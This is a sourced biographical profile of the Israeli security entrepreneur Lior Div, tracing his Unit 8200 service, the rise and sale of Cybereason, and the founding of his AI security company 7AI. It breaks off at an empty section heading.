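# Lior Div: from Israeli military intelligence to Cybereason and 7AI

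## What did Lior Div do before he founded Cybereason?

Lior Div is an Israeli security entrepreneur, born around 1978. By his own account, he spent the first part of his career breaking into computer systems for the Israeli state. He entered Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, in 1996 and served about six years. He then took a computer science degree, worked at two software companies and, from about 2007 to 2012, ran Alfatech, a contractor to Israeli government agencies. In 2012 he co-founded Cybereason, whose software looks for attackers inside a customer's network, and he led the company until 2023. In 2024 he co-founded 7AI, which sells AI agents for security work, and he was still its chief executive when the news outlet CyberScoop featured him in May 2026.

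Signals intelligence means gathering intelligence by intercepting communications and getting into electronic systems. Writers often compare Unit 8200 with the National Security Agency (NSA), which does this for the United States. An endpoint is a device on a network, such as a laptop, server or phone. An alert is an automatic warning from a security tool that something may be wrong, and the security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems and investigates alerts. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

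Nearly everything public about Div's life before 2012 comes from Div himself. He gave the fullest account to Jack Rhysider, host of the podcast Darknet Diaries, in an episode Cybereason paid for. Rhysider told listeners at the start that the episode existed only because of the sponsorship. Neither man had much reason to dwell on the account's weak points, though it may still be true. Div also spoke to trade journalists and to the author of a book on cyberwarfare, and their versions sometimes differ from the sponsored one.

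### Six years in Unit 8200

Div had hoped to become a fighter pilot. Military service is compulsory in Israel, and the army tested him with about a thousand other candidates without telling him which unit or job the tests were for. About 500 survived the first round, then 100, then 20, and finally four, including Div. Alon Arvatz, who interviewed Div for *From Security to Defense*, a chapter of *The Battle for Your Computer*, gives matching figures and dates the selection to 1996, when Div was 18. He also says that medical reasons kept Div off the pilots' course. Div did not mention this to Rhysider, and instead said the testers had known better than he did what he would be good at.

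In Arvatz's version, the army invited all 20 finalists to join Unit 8200, and the four in a thousand were those who won places on a new course inside it. So the ratio describes entry to one small program. The unit as a whole has several thousand soldiers, most of them conscripts aged 18 to 21. Rhysider and Arvatz also got their numbers from the same man, so their agreement is weak confirmation. *The Israeli Unit 8200* (2019), a study by Sean Cordey of ETH Zurich based on public sources, independently supports the general pattern. It describes screening that begins in high school, followed by a psychometric test, rigorous interviews and a skills test. Training then ranges from communications to electrical engineering and Arabic.

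After basic training, Div went through six months of technical instruction. Trainees studied a new subject each week and took a test at the end of it, and anyone who failed could not go home until he passed. The subjects included cellular networks, the internet, how computers work and how to write code. Some of this was already familiar to Div, who told Arvatz that he used to play with Israel's new cellular networks, hoping to listen in on conversations. He learned which unit he had joined only about a month after entering the army. Rhysider explains that members at that time could not tell even their families which unit they were in. In an interview for Silicon Valley Watcher's *Cybereason*, Div praised the breadth of the training because anyone who wants to get ahead of future attacks has to understand all of security, not just one specialty.

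Div then went to officer school. According to Arvatz, he afterwards joined a very small group of officers assigned to work out how the new field of cybersecurity functioned. He stayed longer than conscription required and left as a captain. The operations are secret. When Silicon Valley Watcher asked whether Cybereason's product drew on his work in the unit, Div laughed and said only that the unit has an encyclopedia entry.

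Div writes in *How my dyslexia launched my hacking career* that he commanded a team that took apart other people's hacking operations to see how they worked. He describes the job as to "hack hackers." He traces the habit to childhood, when dyslexia kept him from learning to read letter by letter. Instead, he started with whole sentences or paragraphs and broke them into parts, which he calls reverse-engineering. But he told John Jannarone in *Cybereason CEO on Taking a Military Skillset to Corporations* that Unit 8200 trained him to handle offensive operations. Cybereason's biography of him goes further, crediting his team with attacks on behalf of a state and a 100% success rate in penetrating its targets.

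Studying intruders is a different job from being one, but both require much the same skills, and Div could have done both in six years. The success rate is harder to take seriously, because Cybereason doesn't give the number of targets, the period covered or a definition of success that would let outsiders assess it.

### Commander and "medal of honor"

Company biographies, including Cybereason's and T.E.N.'s *Dior Liv*, whose title misspells his name, call Div a commander in Unit 8200. The phrase can describe any officer who leads a team, and Div writes in his own essay that he commanded one. Some encyclopedia text, however, lists him among the commanders of the whole unit, alongside generals.

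Div's rank of captain makes it implausible that he commanded the unit. Its known commanders in recent decades have been brigadier generals, four ranks above captain, and even the deputy commander is a colonel. When Yair Cohen took charge in 2001, he had served in the unit for about 28 years, while Div was only about 23 years old. The listing appears to rest on a 2021 Newsweek article that described Div as a commander "in" the unit, which an editor seems to have misread as commander "of" it.

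Div told Rhysider that he received a medal of honor for a strategic operation whose details he cannot discuss, and TechSpective's *Cybereason Brings Valuable Perspective to Cybersecurity* (2020) calls it the "Medal of Honor". Israel has no military decoration of that name. The IDF's *Medals* (2021) describes three medals. The Medal of Valor and the Medal of Courage reward heroism in war or combat. The Medal of Distinguished Service is the only one that the army gives for acts away from the battlefield, and 601 soldiers had received it by 2021. Citations are a separate, lower class of award. The Israeli Ministry of Defense's *The Order in which to wear the ribbons* places them in the row beneath the medals and lists three grades, awarded by a brigade commander, the head of a command and the chief of staff.

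Arvatz's account fits this scheme better than Div's phrase does. Arvatz writes that Div received a citation from the chief of military intelligence and another prestigious prize, which he does not name. The citation seems closest to the middle grade, though the ministry's list does not mention the intelligence chief. The prize could be any of several, from the President's Award for Excellence, which goes to 120 soldiers every year, to the Israel Security Prize, which the ministry ranks above even the medals.

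Secrecy does not fully explain why Div's award is described so vaguely, because the Israeli army can evidently name an award while keeping the deed secret. SANS's *Ariel Parnes*, the training organization's biography of a retired colonel from the unit's cyber arm, states that he received the Israel Defense Prize, apparently another translation of the Security Prize. Israel National News' *IDF Medals* reported that a special intelligence unit would receive a chief of staff's citation for reasons the army did not publish, and that a fighter in a special intelligence unit would receive the Medal of Distinguished Service. Most likely, Div earned a real award, probably the citation, and "medal of honor" is a loose translation of it. The phrase is misleading for American readers because the Medal of Honor is the highest military decoration in the United States.

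### University, a start-up and Alfatech

Div went to university after the army, so he learned the theory after years of practice. Most of the dates for this period come from Stackforce's *Lior Div*, a machine-compiled career profile. It lists a computer science degree at the Academic College of Tel Aviv-Yaffo from 2001 to 2004 and a job as a software engineer at a company called Xacct, also from 2001. But six years of service from 1996 would have run to 2002. "Six years" may be a round number, or the profile's dates may be wrong. The second explanation is plausible because the profile also lists him at Xacct until 2006, nearly two years after he supposedly started at the company that bought it.

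The sale of Xacct is the only event in these years that outside reporting confirms. Xacct made mediation software, which collects usage records from telecommunications networks and passes them to billing systems. Amdocs, a much larger supplier of billing systems, agreed to buy it in December 2003, as Globes reported in *Amdocs to pay $29.5m for XACCT*. When the purchase went through, RCR Wireless reported that $13.5 million of the price was cash and the rest Amdocs shares. Amdocs expected to book costs from the deal in the quarter ending March 2004, which fits Stackforce's account that Div led a development group at Amdocs from April. According to the profile, he was an engineer at Xacct, not a founder, so the sale is not evidence of early success as an entrepreneur.

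Div co-founded Alfatech in 2007 and ran it as chief executive. Accounts of its work vary in bluntness. Stackforce's profile calls it a provider of tailor-made cybersecurity solutions. TechSpective describes a forensics and response firm, which reconstructs break-ins and deals with them, but also mentions customers with "security and surveillance operations." T.E.N. says it assisted Israeli government agencies. Div was the most direct, telling Rhysider that the company did hacking, cracking and reverse-engineering, and that it came to serve various government agencies. Rhysider specifies that these were intelligence agencies.

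The gentler descriptions could be accurate rather than a cover story, since one contractor could have done both kinds of work. The blunt version is not necessarily more honest, because Cybereason used its founders' experience as attackers to sell itself and paid for the episode in which Div was speaking. None of these accounts names a client, a contract or a result.

Yonatan Striem-Amit, another veteran of Unit 8200 and later a co-founder of Cybereason, offers some support for this story. He told Aviva Zacks of Safety Detective that in mid-2010 he and Div were talking about cyber operations in the mess hall of an Israeli government institution. Striem-Amit had the same commercial interest in the story as Div, but the scene is an incidental detail and is consistent with Div being a contractor on a government site.

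*Why this founder left Israel's elite cybersecurity unit* (Hofherr, 2016) gives the impression that Div was still in Unit 8200 when Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment, became public in 2010. If he joined in 1996 and stayed six years, he had left the unit about eight years earlier. His remark to Hofherr that "we used to run in the shadows" until the publicity over Stuxnet makes more sense if he was recalling his work as a contractor.

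### How Div describes a state hacking operation

Div calls himself a former nation-state hacker, meaning someone who breaks into computer systems on behalf of a government. Either job could justify the label, the army post directly and the Alfatech work indirectly, but the evidence for both comes from Div and people who went into business with him.

Div's most detailed account of the work is about his time at Alfatech. He gave it to Rhysider immediately after describing the contractor, and he didn't name a target, tool or date. He said an operation begins with a need to obtain, alter or gain access to some information. The team finds out where the information is and plans how to reach it. Getting in may require deception. Div's example is a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. While the defenders think the flood is the whole attack, someone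 installs software on one of their machines.

Div complains that most stories about hacking stop at that point, when the long part of the job has only just begun. The intruders first have to work out which machine they are on. They then move to other machines, mapping the network as they go, until they find the data they came for and begin to collect it. Getting the data out of the organization is another problem, and can be a separate operation. When one government spies on another, the intruders also want to stay and keep collecting, so they plant backdoors, hidden ways in that let them return if the defenders find them and force them out.

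In other interviews, Div has described how attackers organize such work, without tying the remarks to either employer. He told Silicon Valley Watcher that as many as 50 people may take part in one attack, in specialist teams that have to meet milestones much as software developers do. One team breaks in, others find the right data or cover the tracks, and another stages a deception to mask the real activity. In Xconomy's *Age of Cybereason*, a 2014 interview, he said real hacking is "very slow, very quiet" and compared hacking to a huge project with many subprojects. One of these might be to get information from a board meeting, record it, send it out and use it to plan the next step.

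Div connects his army service with his training in offensive operations, the team that dismantled other hackers' work, and the mission that earned him an award. The step-by-step account comes from his description of the contractor. Cybereason's publicity emphasizes the famous Unit 8200, but according to these dates, Div had left the unit about a decade before he founded the company. His more recent experience of operations came from Alfatech, the least publicly documented part of his career. During those years, he and Striem-Amit began to think about what defenders could do after an intruder had got in, in the mess hall conversation that Striem-Amit recalled to Zacks.

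## How did Cybereason begin, and what did its product do?

Div founded Cybereason in 2012 with Yonatan Striem-Amit and Yossi Naar, two other veterans of Unit 8200. According to Silicon Valley Watcher, the three had worked together in the unit. Div became chief executive, Striem-Amit chief technology officer, and Naar chief visionary officer. RSA Conference's *Yonatan Striem-Amit* describes Striem-Amit as a machine learning specialist who had applied data analysis to security for the Israeli army and government agencies, and who then ran development at the start-up Watchdox. Naar was a software architect who had built security systems for the defense industry and large data systems for advertising. Infosecurity Magazine's *Yossi Naar* credits him with the in-memory graph engine at the center of Cybereason's product.

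### Why they started it

Div says Stuxnet prompted the decision to start Cybereason. He told Rhysider that it gave the public its first real demonstration of a government using software to cause physical damage. He and his co-founders already knew from their own work that a determined attacker could get into almost any network, and they expected other people would now understand it too. Div left Alfatech, which he was still running, to start the new company.

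Stuxnet explains when Cybereason was founded better than how its product was designed. Div described the worm as running by itself, with no contact with the outside world, but Cybereason built its software to catch people who spend weeks or months moving around inside a network. Striem-Amit didn't mention Stuxnet when he told Zacks that the idea came from his mess hall conversation with Div.

Their argument reverses a common complaint in security, that defenders have to stop every attack while an attacker has to succeed only once. Striem-Amit thought that after a break-in, the intruder still has many steps to take in unfamiliar surroundings, and a defender who notices any one of them can trace the rest. This works only if the defenders are watching wherever the intruder goes and can tell those steps from ordinary work.

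### From sensor to Malop

Cybereason's product looked for suspicious behavior. It belongs to a category called endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records what happens on endpoints, looks for signs of an attack and helps stop it. Traditional antivirus software checks files against a list of known malicious ones, so it can miss a program that nobody has seen before. It also has nothing to match when intruders use only software already on the victim's machines, a practice known as "living off the land."

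The process begins with a sensor, a small program on each endpoint that records activity such as which programs are running and what they connect to. Accounts differ on how much it sends back. In 2014 Div told Xconomy that Cybereason collected less than a megabyte a day from each machine, because it was looking for rare events and reducing the rest. By 2020 TechSpective reported that Cybereason sent all the data to the cloud unfiltered. The design may have changed in between, or "unfiltered" may be a loose description.

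The sensors send their records to central detection servers, which customers could run themselves or use through the cloud. There the software builds a graph of which users, machines, files and programs have interacted, and the servers keep it in working memory so they can search it quickly as new data arrives. Div compared the graph to Facebook's map of friendships when he spoke to Hackett and Pressman (2019), in *Meet the Humble CEO Who Wants to Build the Biggest Cybersecurity Company*. The software also learns what is normal in each organization, including working hours and who uses which applications. For example, Div told Hackett (2015), in *Israeli security startup Cybereason raises $59 million in funding round*, that if many people have the same version of Microsoft Word, the system can compare all the copies and find the one that is behaving differently.

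Cybereason's *Fact to MalOp*, part of the product's documentation, sets out four levels of analysis:

- **Facts** are the raw records from the sensors.
- **Evidence** is a recognizable pattern in those facts, which may be harmless. One example is a program connecting to the port used for remote desktop sessions, something that IT staff do all the time.
- **Suspicions** are activities, or combinations of evidence, that might be malicious. Cybereason deliberately sets a low threshold here so as not to miss an attack.
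- **A Malop**, short for "malicious operation," is a set of related suspicious activities that very probably belong to a real attack.

Suppose that Word starts an unfamiliar program on a laptop, the program opens a remote session on a server, and a new administrator account then appears there. Separate tools might raise three alerts, and a different analyst might dismiss each one. The graph connects the events through the program, the user and the two machines, so an analyst can see them as a single case with a timeline. The software then proposes a response, such as blocking an internet address or removing a program from the infected machines. Div advised customers not to shut an attack down at once, because they needed to learn what the intruders wanted and whether the visible activity was a decoy. However, intruders can keep stealing data while the defenders watch.

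The product's main practical benefit was supposed to be less work for analysts. Large companies can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to Security Boulevard's *The Cybereason Difference Introduction to the Malop* (2021), which presents the company's case. TahawulTech reported in 2020 that one analyst could look after 150,000 endpoints with Cybereason, against an industry benchmark of 20,000. The article doesn't give a source for either number, and even if they are right, they measure staffing, not how many attacks the software missed. If the software is too strict in the last step, from suspicion to Malop, it hides real attacks, and if it is too lenient, analysts must again sort through false positives (warnings raised by harmless activity). Cybereason's documentation doesn't give a rate for either error.

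### The mobile network with 50,000 sensors

Div's main story about the product working involves a large mobile network. He is the only source for it. He tells it in the podcast episode that Cybereason paid for, and he doesn't name the customer or give a date.

The network's staff had noticed odd traces and suspected an attack, but none of their security tools could show what was happening. Cybereason deployed 50,000 sensors in a few days and found nothing. Div asked whether the customer had installed them on every machine, and the staff eventually admitted they hadn't. Once they installed the rest, signs of an intrusion appeared immediately.

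Div says his team traced the attack to China through debugging comments left in one of the intruders' programs, which led them to a Chinese company and then to its owner. He says they then proved that the Chinese government was responsible, but he doesn't give the evidence for this step, which is usually the hardest. But in early 2014 he had told Xconomy that nobody could really tell where attacks came from and that focusing on the attacker's identity wasn't useful.

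The customer doubted the findings. On a call, Striem-Amit said that the intruders had the administrator password for every system, and the staff laughed because they had changed it two days earlier. Striem-Amit then read the new password to them, and Div remembers almost three minutes of silence.

This is technically plausible. Intruders who are still inside a network can steal a new password the same way they stole the old one, and they sometimes type passwords into commands that a sensor records. Cybereason's researchers later published such a command from another attack, with the password blacked out. The story also shows that the method depends heavily on complete coverage, because a screen showing no attack didn't prove the intruders were gone while some machines had no sensor.

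Rhysider called the mobile network Cybereason's first customer, but it was more likely the first very large one. Div dates the development of the graph technology to between 2012 and May 2015 and presents the network story as what came next. But the company had launched its product in February 2014, when Globes' *Cybereason raises $4.6m* (2014) reported that several sites in the United States and Israel were already using it. That month, Xconomy listed customers in media, utilities, finance and other industries, but none in telecommunications.

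### Spying through mobile carriers

Cybereason published far more about a later case. In 2018 it found intruders in the network of another mobile carrier, which Tech Monitor describes as a new customer. *Operation Soft Cell*, published in June 2019 by Cybereason researchers Levi, Dahan and Serper, explains how the attack worked.

The first sign was a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider control a web server, on an internet-facing machine. The intruders used it to map the network and steal passwords. They then moved from machine to machine until they controlled the server that manages every user account, and created powerful accounts of their own so they could return. Each time the defenders stopped them, they left and later returned with altered tools. Cybereason helped the carrier through four more waves of attacks in six months.

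The intruders wanted call records, which show whom a customer called, when, from where and on what device. They put the stolen data in encrypted archives, but Div told Globes, in *Israeli co Cybereason reveals huge telecom hack*, that his investigators found the password in the attackers' malware. The archives held more than 100 gigabytes on about twenty of the network's millions of subscribers, including six months of their locations. The spies did not need to touch the targets' phones, and Div told Satter (2019), in *A Real-Life Thriller*, that the targets themselves had not been hacked.

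The investigators found the other victims because the attackers had made the mistake of using one server for several operations under different names. Levi and colleagues searched collections of malware for files containing the server's names or address, ran those files in a test environment and saw them connect to domains associated with other carriers. Satter reported that this led to about ten more companies.

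The start date of the spying is less clear. Levi and colleagues say in their summary that it began by 2012 at the latest, but in their conclusion they say by 2017. TechCrunch reported seven years of break-ins, which matches the earlier date. The later date is safer, because the researchers say they had identified an attacker active inside carriers for at least two years, and they don't explain what evidence dates the campaign back to 2012.

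The researchers were much more careful about attribution than Div was in his story about the first network. They expressed high confidence that the attackers had links to China and probably worked for a state. They thought the attackers were most likely APT10, a group that US authorities connect to the Chinese government, or someone who shared its tools and methods. But several of those tools were available to anyone, and the researchers could not rule out an impostor. Div told Satter that the clues were so obvious that he sometimes wondered whether someone had planted them to incriminate APT10.

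Cybereason did not name the carriers or the people whose records the attackers took. Div described the targets as mostly from politics and the military but would not tell Satter even which continent was involved, although Tom's Guide reported that none of the carriers were in North America. He did not know whether anyone had warned the targets, because Cybereason had left that to the carriers. The researchers also withheld the file fingerprints and internet addresses that would have let other companies search their own networks and let outside experts check the findings. They presented the work that October at VB2019, a security conference in London (Grooten, 2019, *VB2019 paper*). Experts there could question their reasoning, but that is not the same as examining the evidence. Even so, the detailed account of the attackers' methods is the strongest public evidence that Cybereason could follow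 a long intrusion as Div had promised.

### Did the founders invent EDR?

The dates don't support the claim in VentureFizz's *7AI*, a jobs-site profile of Div's next company, that he and Striem-Amit "invented the Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) market."

In July 2013 Anton Chuvakin (2013), then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, proposed the name "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" for tools that detect and investigate suspicious activity on endpoints. By 2015 the industry had shortened it to EDR. SANS's *Dr. Anton Chuvakin* also credits him with the term. Such tools already existed. His examples included products from Mandiant, Carbon Black, Guidance Software, RSA, CounterTack and CrowdStrike, but not Cybereason, which launched its product in February 2014. CrowdStrike had announced itself with $26 million in funding two years before that launch, according to CrowdStrike (2012).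 Carbon Black was established enough for another security company, Bit9, to buy it in February 2014, as Fortune (2017) reported.

Cybereason was an early competitor in a market that other companies had opened. Chuvakin noted that the early tools differed in how much analysis they did on the endpoint and how much centrally. Cybereason focused on central analysis, joining events from many machines into one case, and was describing that approach publicly by February 2014. It may have been ahead of its rivals in this, though Xconomy thought at the time that two other Boston-area firms, CounterTack and Fidelis, had a similar approach.

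### Growth to 2019

Cybereason launched from a new headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with $4.6 million from the venture firm Charles River Ventures and a team of 18, according to Xconomy's *Cybereason Lands $4,600,000 Series A Round* (2014). Div moved to the Boston area, while most of the staff stayed in Tel Aviv. Hofherr reported that by the end of 2016 the company had more than 200 employees and headquarters in central Boston.

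Two of Cybereason's customers became investors in 2015. The defense contractor Lockheed Martin joined a $25 million round in May. In October the Japanese telecommunications group SoftBank contributed $50 million to a $59 million round and agreed to distribute the product in Japan. Div said in Globes' *Cybereason raises $84m in four months* (2015) that he was deliberately repeating the Lockheed arrangement, in which a large customer also invests and resells the software. SoftBank invested another $100 million in June 2017. Cooley (2017), SoftBank's law firm on the deal, described SoftBank as Cybereason's biggest investor and one of its biggest customers and distributors, and said Cybereason's revenue had grown by 500 percent in the previous year.

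SoftBank's investment was some evidence of the product's quality, because SoftBank had used it. But the growth is harder to interpret because some of the revenue came from SoftBank, which would profit if Cybereason's value rose. Neither Cooley nor Cybereason disclosed SoftBank's share of the revenue. The growth percentage is also hard to assess without the starting figure.

In August 2019, six weeks after the report on the mobile carriers, Cybereason announced another $200 million from SoftBank and its affiliates. The company described this as "investments and commitments" in a statement carried in ITWeb's *Cybereason raises $200m to disrupt the EPP market* (2019), so some of the money may not have arrived yet. The round brought Cybereason's total funding to about $400 million. An unnamed source told Hackett and Pressman that the deal valued the company at more than $1 billion. SoftBank led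 the round, so that valuation largely reflected the judgment of an investor that already had a large stake.

CyberScoop reported that Cybereason hoped to go public within two years. Div told Hackett and Pressman that he wanted to build "the biggest cybersecurity company that exists ever," then added, "in a humble way, step by step." About a year later, the company had more than 600 employees and over 700 customers, according to TahawulTech.

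## Why did Div leave Cybereason, and what became of it?

Div stepped down as chief executive on April 3, 2023, after a year in which Cybereason gave up on a stock-market listing and laid off about 300 people. He said the job no longer suited him. The same day, SoftBank led another investment in the company, and a SoftBank executive replaced him. Three weeks later it emerged that the new shares had sold for less than a tenth of the 2021 price.

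### The listing that never happened

Liberty Strategic Capital, the investment firm of former US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, led a $275 million investment in Cybereason in July 2021. Google Cloud added $50 million in October, so some accounts give a total of $325 million. Globes' *Israeli cybersecurity co Cybereason raises $100m* (2023) gives $355 million, which matches neither figure and may be an error.

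Published valuations from that time range from $2.5 billion, in The Information, to $3.2 billion, in Globes' *Cybereason to lay off 17% of workforce* (2022). Part of the gap may come from whether the writers counted the $325 million in new money. Adding it to the $2.73 billion in Globes' *Cybereason raises $120m after CEO steps down* gives just over $3 billion, close to the $3.1 billion in *From $3 billion to $300 million in one year*, an analysis in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist.

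In February 2022 Sen and Hu reported for Reuters that Cybereason had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Their unnamed sources thought the IPO could value Cybereason at more than $5 billion and might happen in the second half of the year. In 2019 Cybereason had hoped to list within two years, so it was late. Its main rivals, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, had already gone public, and MSSP Alert put their values that month at $40.6 billion and $12.5 billion.

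Cybereason had been hiring as if the listing were certain. Globes' *Israeli cybersecurity co Cybereason lays off 100* found, using LinkedIn data, that the company's workforce had grown by 61% in a year, to about 1,500. Then technology shares fell and investors lost interest in new listings. Cybereason laid off about 100 people in June 2022 and another 200 in October. The company said the October cut was 17% of its staff, which implies it had just under 1,200 employees by then.

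Just before the second round of layoffs, The Information reported that Cybereason had dropped the IPO and hired JPMorgan to find a buyer. The claim about JPMorgan came from one person with direct knowledge. On October 26 (Gately, 2022, *Cybereason Not Looking for Buyer, Plans to Stay Independent*), Div replied in a message to staff, which Cybereason published, "We are not looking to sell the business."

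Calcalist also doubted the report in *Cyber unicorn Cybereason sacks 200 employees, 17% of workforce*, and added that the company had turned down a significant offer that summer. But Div didn't mention JPMorgan, and his denial was in the present tense, so Cybereason could have hired the bank, disliked the offers and stopped looking before he spoke. A later lawsuit refers to a debt that Cybereason owed JPMorgan, but the debt isn't evidence that the company was looking for a buyer.

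### Did Div jump, or did SoftBank push him?

Cybereason (2023) announced the $100 million investment and the change of chief executive in the same statement. SoftBank Corp., the group's Japanese telecommunications company, led the investment. Eric Gan, an executive vice president there, would run Cybereason, subject to the board's approval, and Div would become an adviser. Gan had dealt with Cybereason since SoftBank first invested in 2015. Before that, he had co-founded a telecommunications company and worked as an analyst at Goldman Sachs.

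Div gave two reasons for leaving. In a farewell email that Cybereason published, he wrote that he was "ready to start my next chapter." Calcalist's *SoftBank invests another $100 million in cyber unicorn Cybereason, replaces CEO* also reports him saying that the role had become more operational than entrepreneurial and should go to someone used to managing a company of that size. He said that Cybereason had just had an excellent quarter and met all its sales goals.

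This explanation is believable. After two rounds of layoffs, the work ahead was mostly cutting costs, which many founders dislike. Div also had 7AI's first funding by that September, so he was ready to start something else.

Still, the timing suggests that his departure was part of the deal. Cybereason needed money, SoftBank supplied it, and a SoftBank executive got the top job. Globes' *Cybereason valuation cut by over 90%* (2023) reprinted Gan's remark to Axios that "coupling this new round with a new management team" would prepare the company for long-term growth.

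None of the reports from that month quotes a director, investor or colleague saying that SoftBank forced Div out. Calcalist's analysis mentions "the removal of the CEO" in its subheading, but the article says he resigned and offers no evidence of a dismissal. The public evidence is consistent with Div offering to go, SoftBank making his exit a condition, or both sides wanting the same thing.

### What a 90% fall does to a founder's shares

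On the day of the announcement, Globes and Calcalist assumed that SoftBank had paid about the same price as investors had in 2021. Globes reasoned that the valuation would not have changed much, since the money came from existing investors. Three weeks later, Axios reported that the new shares were priced more than 90% below the 2021 price, based on a form Cybereason had filed in Delaware to authorize them. Nasdaq Private Market, which deals in the shares of private companies, had noticed the form.

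If the company was worth $3.1 billion in 2021, a 90% fall in the share price would leave the existing shares worth $310 million, and the $100 million in new cash would bring the total to $410 million. The fall was a little more than 90%, so the true total was somewhat lower, consistent with the $300 million to $400 million Calcalist reported. The research firm PitchBook gave a higher figure of $475 million for September 2023.

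A hypothetical founder with 5% of Cybereason would have held a stake worth $155 million on paper in 2021 and $15.5 million after the valuation fell. The founder's share would also have shrunk to 3.8%, because the $100 million invested in 2023 bought about 24% of the company. At the 2021 price, it would have bought about 3%. Gan said the company had limited this dilution by raising no more than it needed. Raising less did help, but the low price had a far larger effect on dilution.

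Even $15.5 million could be an overestimate. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which entitles them to get their money back before holders of ordinary shares, such as founders and employees, receive anything. Cybereason had raised about $850 million by April 2023. If all of that money carried a standard preference, a $410 million sale would have gone entirely to the investors, leaving nothing for the founder's 3.8%. The problem was common enough that year that *Growth Equity Israel Update Spring 2023* (2023), a review by the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, discussed how to value preferred shares after such falls in company value.

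An IPO would have changed this, because preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones when a company lists. So the cancelled listing could have cost founders more than the fall in price alone would have. But investors sometimes waive preferences, and companies sometimes give managers new shares after such a fall. Cybereason has not published its terms, and the reports don't include the size of Div's holding.

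### Cybereason under Gan, and its sale

Thomson reported in The Register that by November 2023 Gan was telling the board that Cybereason needed another $100 million quickly, because its auditors would not otherwise approve the accounts. Seven months earlier, he had said that the company had raised what it needed. In March 2024 Cybereason laid off several dozen more people. That November it announced a merger with Trustwave, an American security company.

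The board could not agree on how to pay for this. In February 2025 Gan sued Mnuchin and SoftBank's Vision Fund, a separate investment arm of the SoftBank group, in a Delaware court. According to Claims Journal (2025), he accused them of trying to keep control by blocking plans to raise up to $150 million, and warned that Cybereason would go bankrupt without the money. His complaint lists 13 rejected proposals. It also describes a split within SoftBank, since the director SoftBank's side had nominated was reportedly dismayed by the Vision Fund's conduct and had stopped attending meetings. The Vision Fund and Mnuchin's firm said the suit had no merit.

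Gan had interests of his own. He and his family office owned about 6.8% of Cybereason, slightly more than Mnuchin's firm, and he alleged that the investors' rival plan would have shut management out. He resigned in March 2025 and dropped his claims in May, so the court never ruled on the dispute.

Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank-Backed Cybereason CEO Quits After Boardroom Turmoil* (2025) reported that the Trustwave merger had collapsed too. Manish Narula, the finance chief and a former SoftBank executive, took over from Gan. SoftBank Corp., the Vision Fund and Mnuchin's firm had failed for months to agree on a rescue, but they invested $120 million together less than a week after Gan left. The timing could support Gan's claim that the investors wanted control, or their view that his proposals were the obstacle.

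LevelBlue, which runs security for other companies, bought Trustwave that summer and agreed in October to buy Cybereason, so Trustwave and Cybereason ended up with the same owner after all. LevelBlue completed the Cybereason purchase in November 2025. SoftBank Corp., the Vision Fund and Mnuchin's firm became investors in LevelBlue, and Mnuchin joined its board.

The companies did not disclose a price. Calcalist's *LevelBlue acquires Cybereason in a quiet end to a once-soaring cybersecurity star* suggested that LevelBlue had paid in shares. Earlier that year Forge, a marketplace for private-company shares, had listed Cybereason at $813 million, about twice Calcalist's estimate for 2023. Cybereason had raised another $120 million by then. The Forge figure is a poor guide to what LevelBlue paid, because such listings often multiply the latest share price by the total number of shares, as if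 ordinary and preferred shares were worth the same.

### How much of the decline was Div's fault?

The market accounts for a large part of the fall up to 2023. SentinelOne, a rival that did manage to list, sold a similar product, and Insurance Journal (2023) reported that its shares had lost 80% of their value in two years. The same fall would have left Cybereason's 2021 shares worth about $620 million, but SoftBank's price implied less than $310 million. The comparison is rough because the periods differ by a few months and the prices were set differently. Thousands of investors set SentinelOne's price, while one existing shareholder led the purchase of Cybereason's new shares when the company had few other options.

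Other security companies were in trouble. Dark Reading's *Layoffs Mount as Cybersecurity Vendors Hunker Down* (2022) counted 32 that had announced layoffs or restructuring in six months. Venture funding for the industry fell from $7.9 billion in the third quarter of 2021 to $3.1 billion a year later. Two other heavily funded firms also cut staff, Lacework by 20% and OneTrust by 25%.

Div is most clearly responsible for how vulnerable Cybereason was when funding ran short. He told employees in October 2022 that the company had "invested aggressively" in research, sales and marketing before its planned IPO. *The Reaper Comes For Cyber Unicorns*, the research firm Forrester's commentary on the June layoffs, quotes him as admitting that Cybereason was "not optimized as a business." Investors were rewarding fast growth in 2021, and a slower-growing company might have raised less, but Div chose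 to build up costs that only a successful IPO could comfortably support.

Globes also blames Cybereason for paying too much attention to Japan and too little to the United States. Japan was an easy market because SoftBank distributed the product there, so the relationship that helped Cybereason grow may have left it weaker in the larger American market.

The effect of competition is harder to measure. Calcalist described Cybereason as less dominant in the United States than its rivals, and Globes reported in April 2023 that revenue had fallen because of the slowdown and stronger competition. Neither gives market shares, lost customers or the size of the fall. Calcalist put peak revenue at about $100 million, which made the 2021 valuation 30 times revenue, and wrote that the 2023 price was five to seven times revenue. If revenue were still $100 million, the 2023 price would have been $500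 million to $700 million, well above the reported 2023 valuation. Revenue may have dropped substantially, or the multiple may have been lower than Calcalist reported. Div's statement that the company had met its sales goals doesn't settle this, because he didn't say what the goals were.

The product was probably not the main problem while Div was in charge. Gartner placed Cybereason among the leaders in endpoint security in 2022. By 2024 Gartner placed it above only Broadcom, according to Globes. That was more than a year after Div left, though cuts he made in 2022 could have contributed.

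SoftBank and Mnuchin's firm bear more responsibility for what happened after 2023, when they sat on a deadlocked board. For the earlier period, the case against SoftBank is mixed. Calcalist reported that SoftBank, after heavy losses on the office company WeWork, had told all its companies to make massive cuts immediately. A separate Calcalist commentary presents Cybereason as an example of the problems with how SoftBank invests. But SoftBank had also funded much of Cybereason's growth, and it kept investing when others did not.

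Cybereason filed its IPO accounts confidentially and then cancelled the listing, so it never had to publish them. They would show how fast the company was losing money in 2021 and whether customers were leaving for CrowdStrike or SentinelOne.

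## What is Div building at 7AI, and how good is his case for it?

7AI sells AI agents that investigate security alerts. Since the summer of 2026 it has also sold tools for detecting attacks and for finding intruders who haven't set off an alert. Customers say the agents save their analysts a lot of work. Outsiders can't tell how many real attacks the agents dismiss by mistake, because 7AI's announcements don't give a figure. Div's general argument, that defenders need AI because attackers have it, is better supported than the case for his product.

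### Founding and funding

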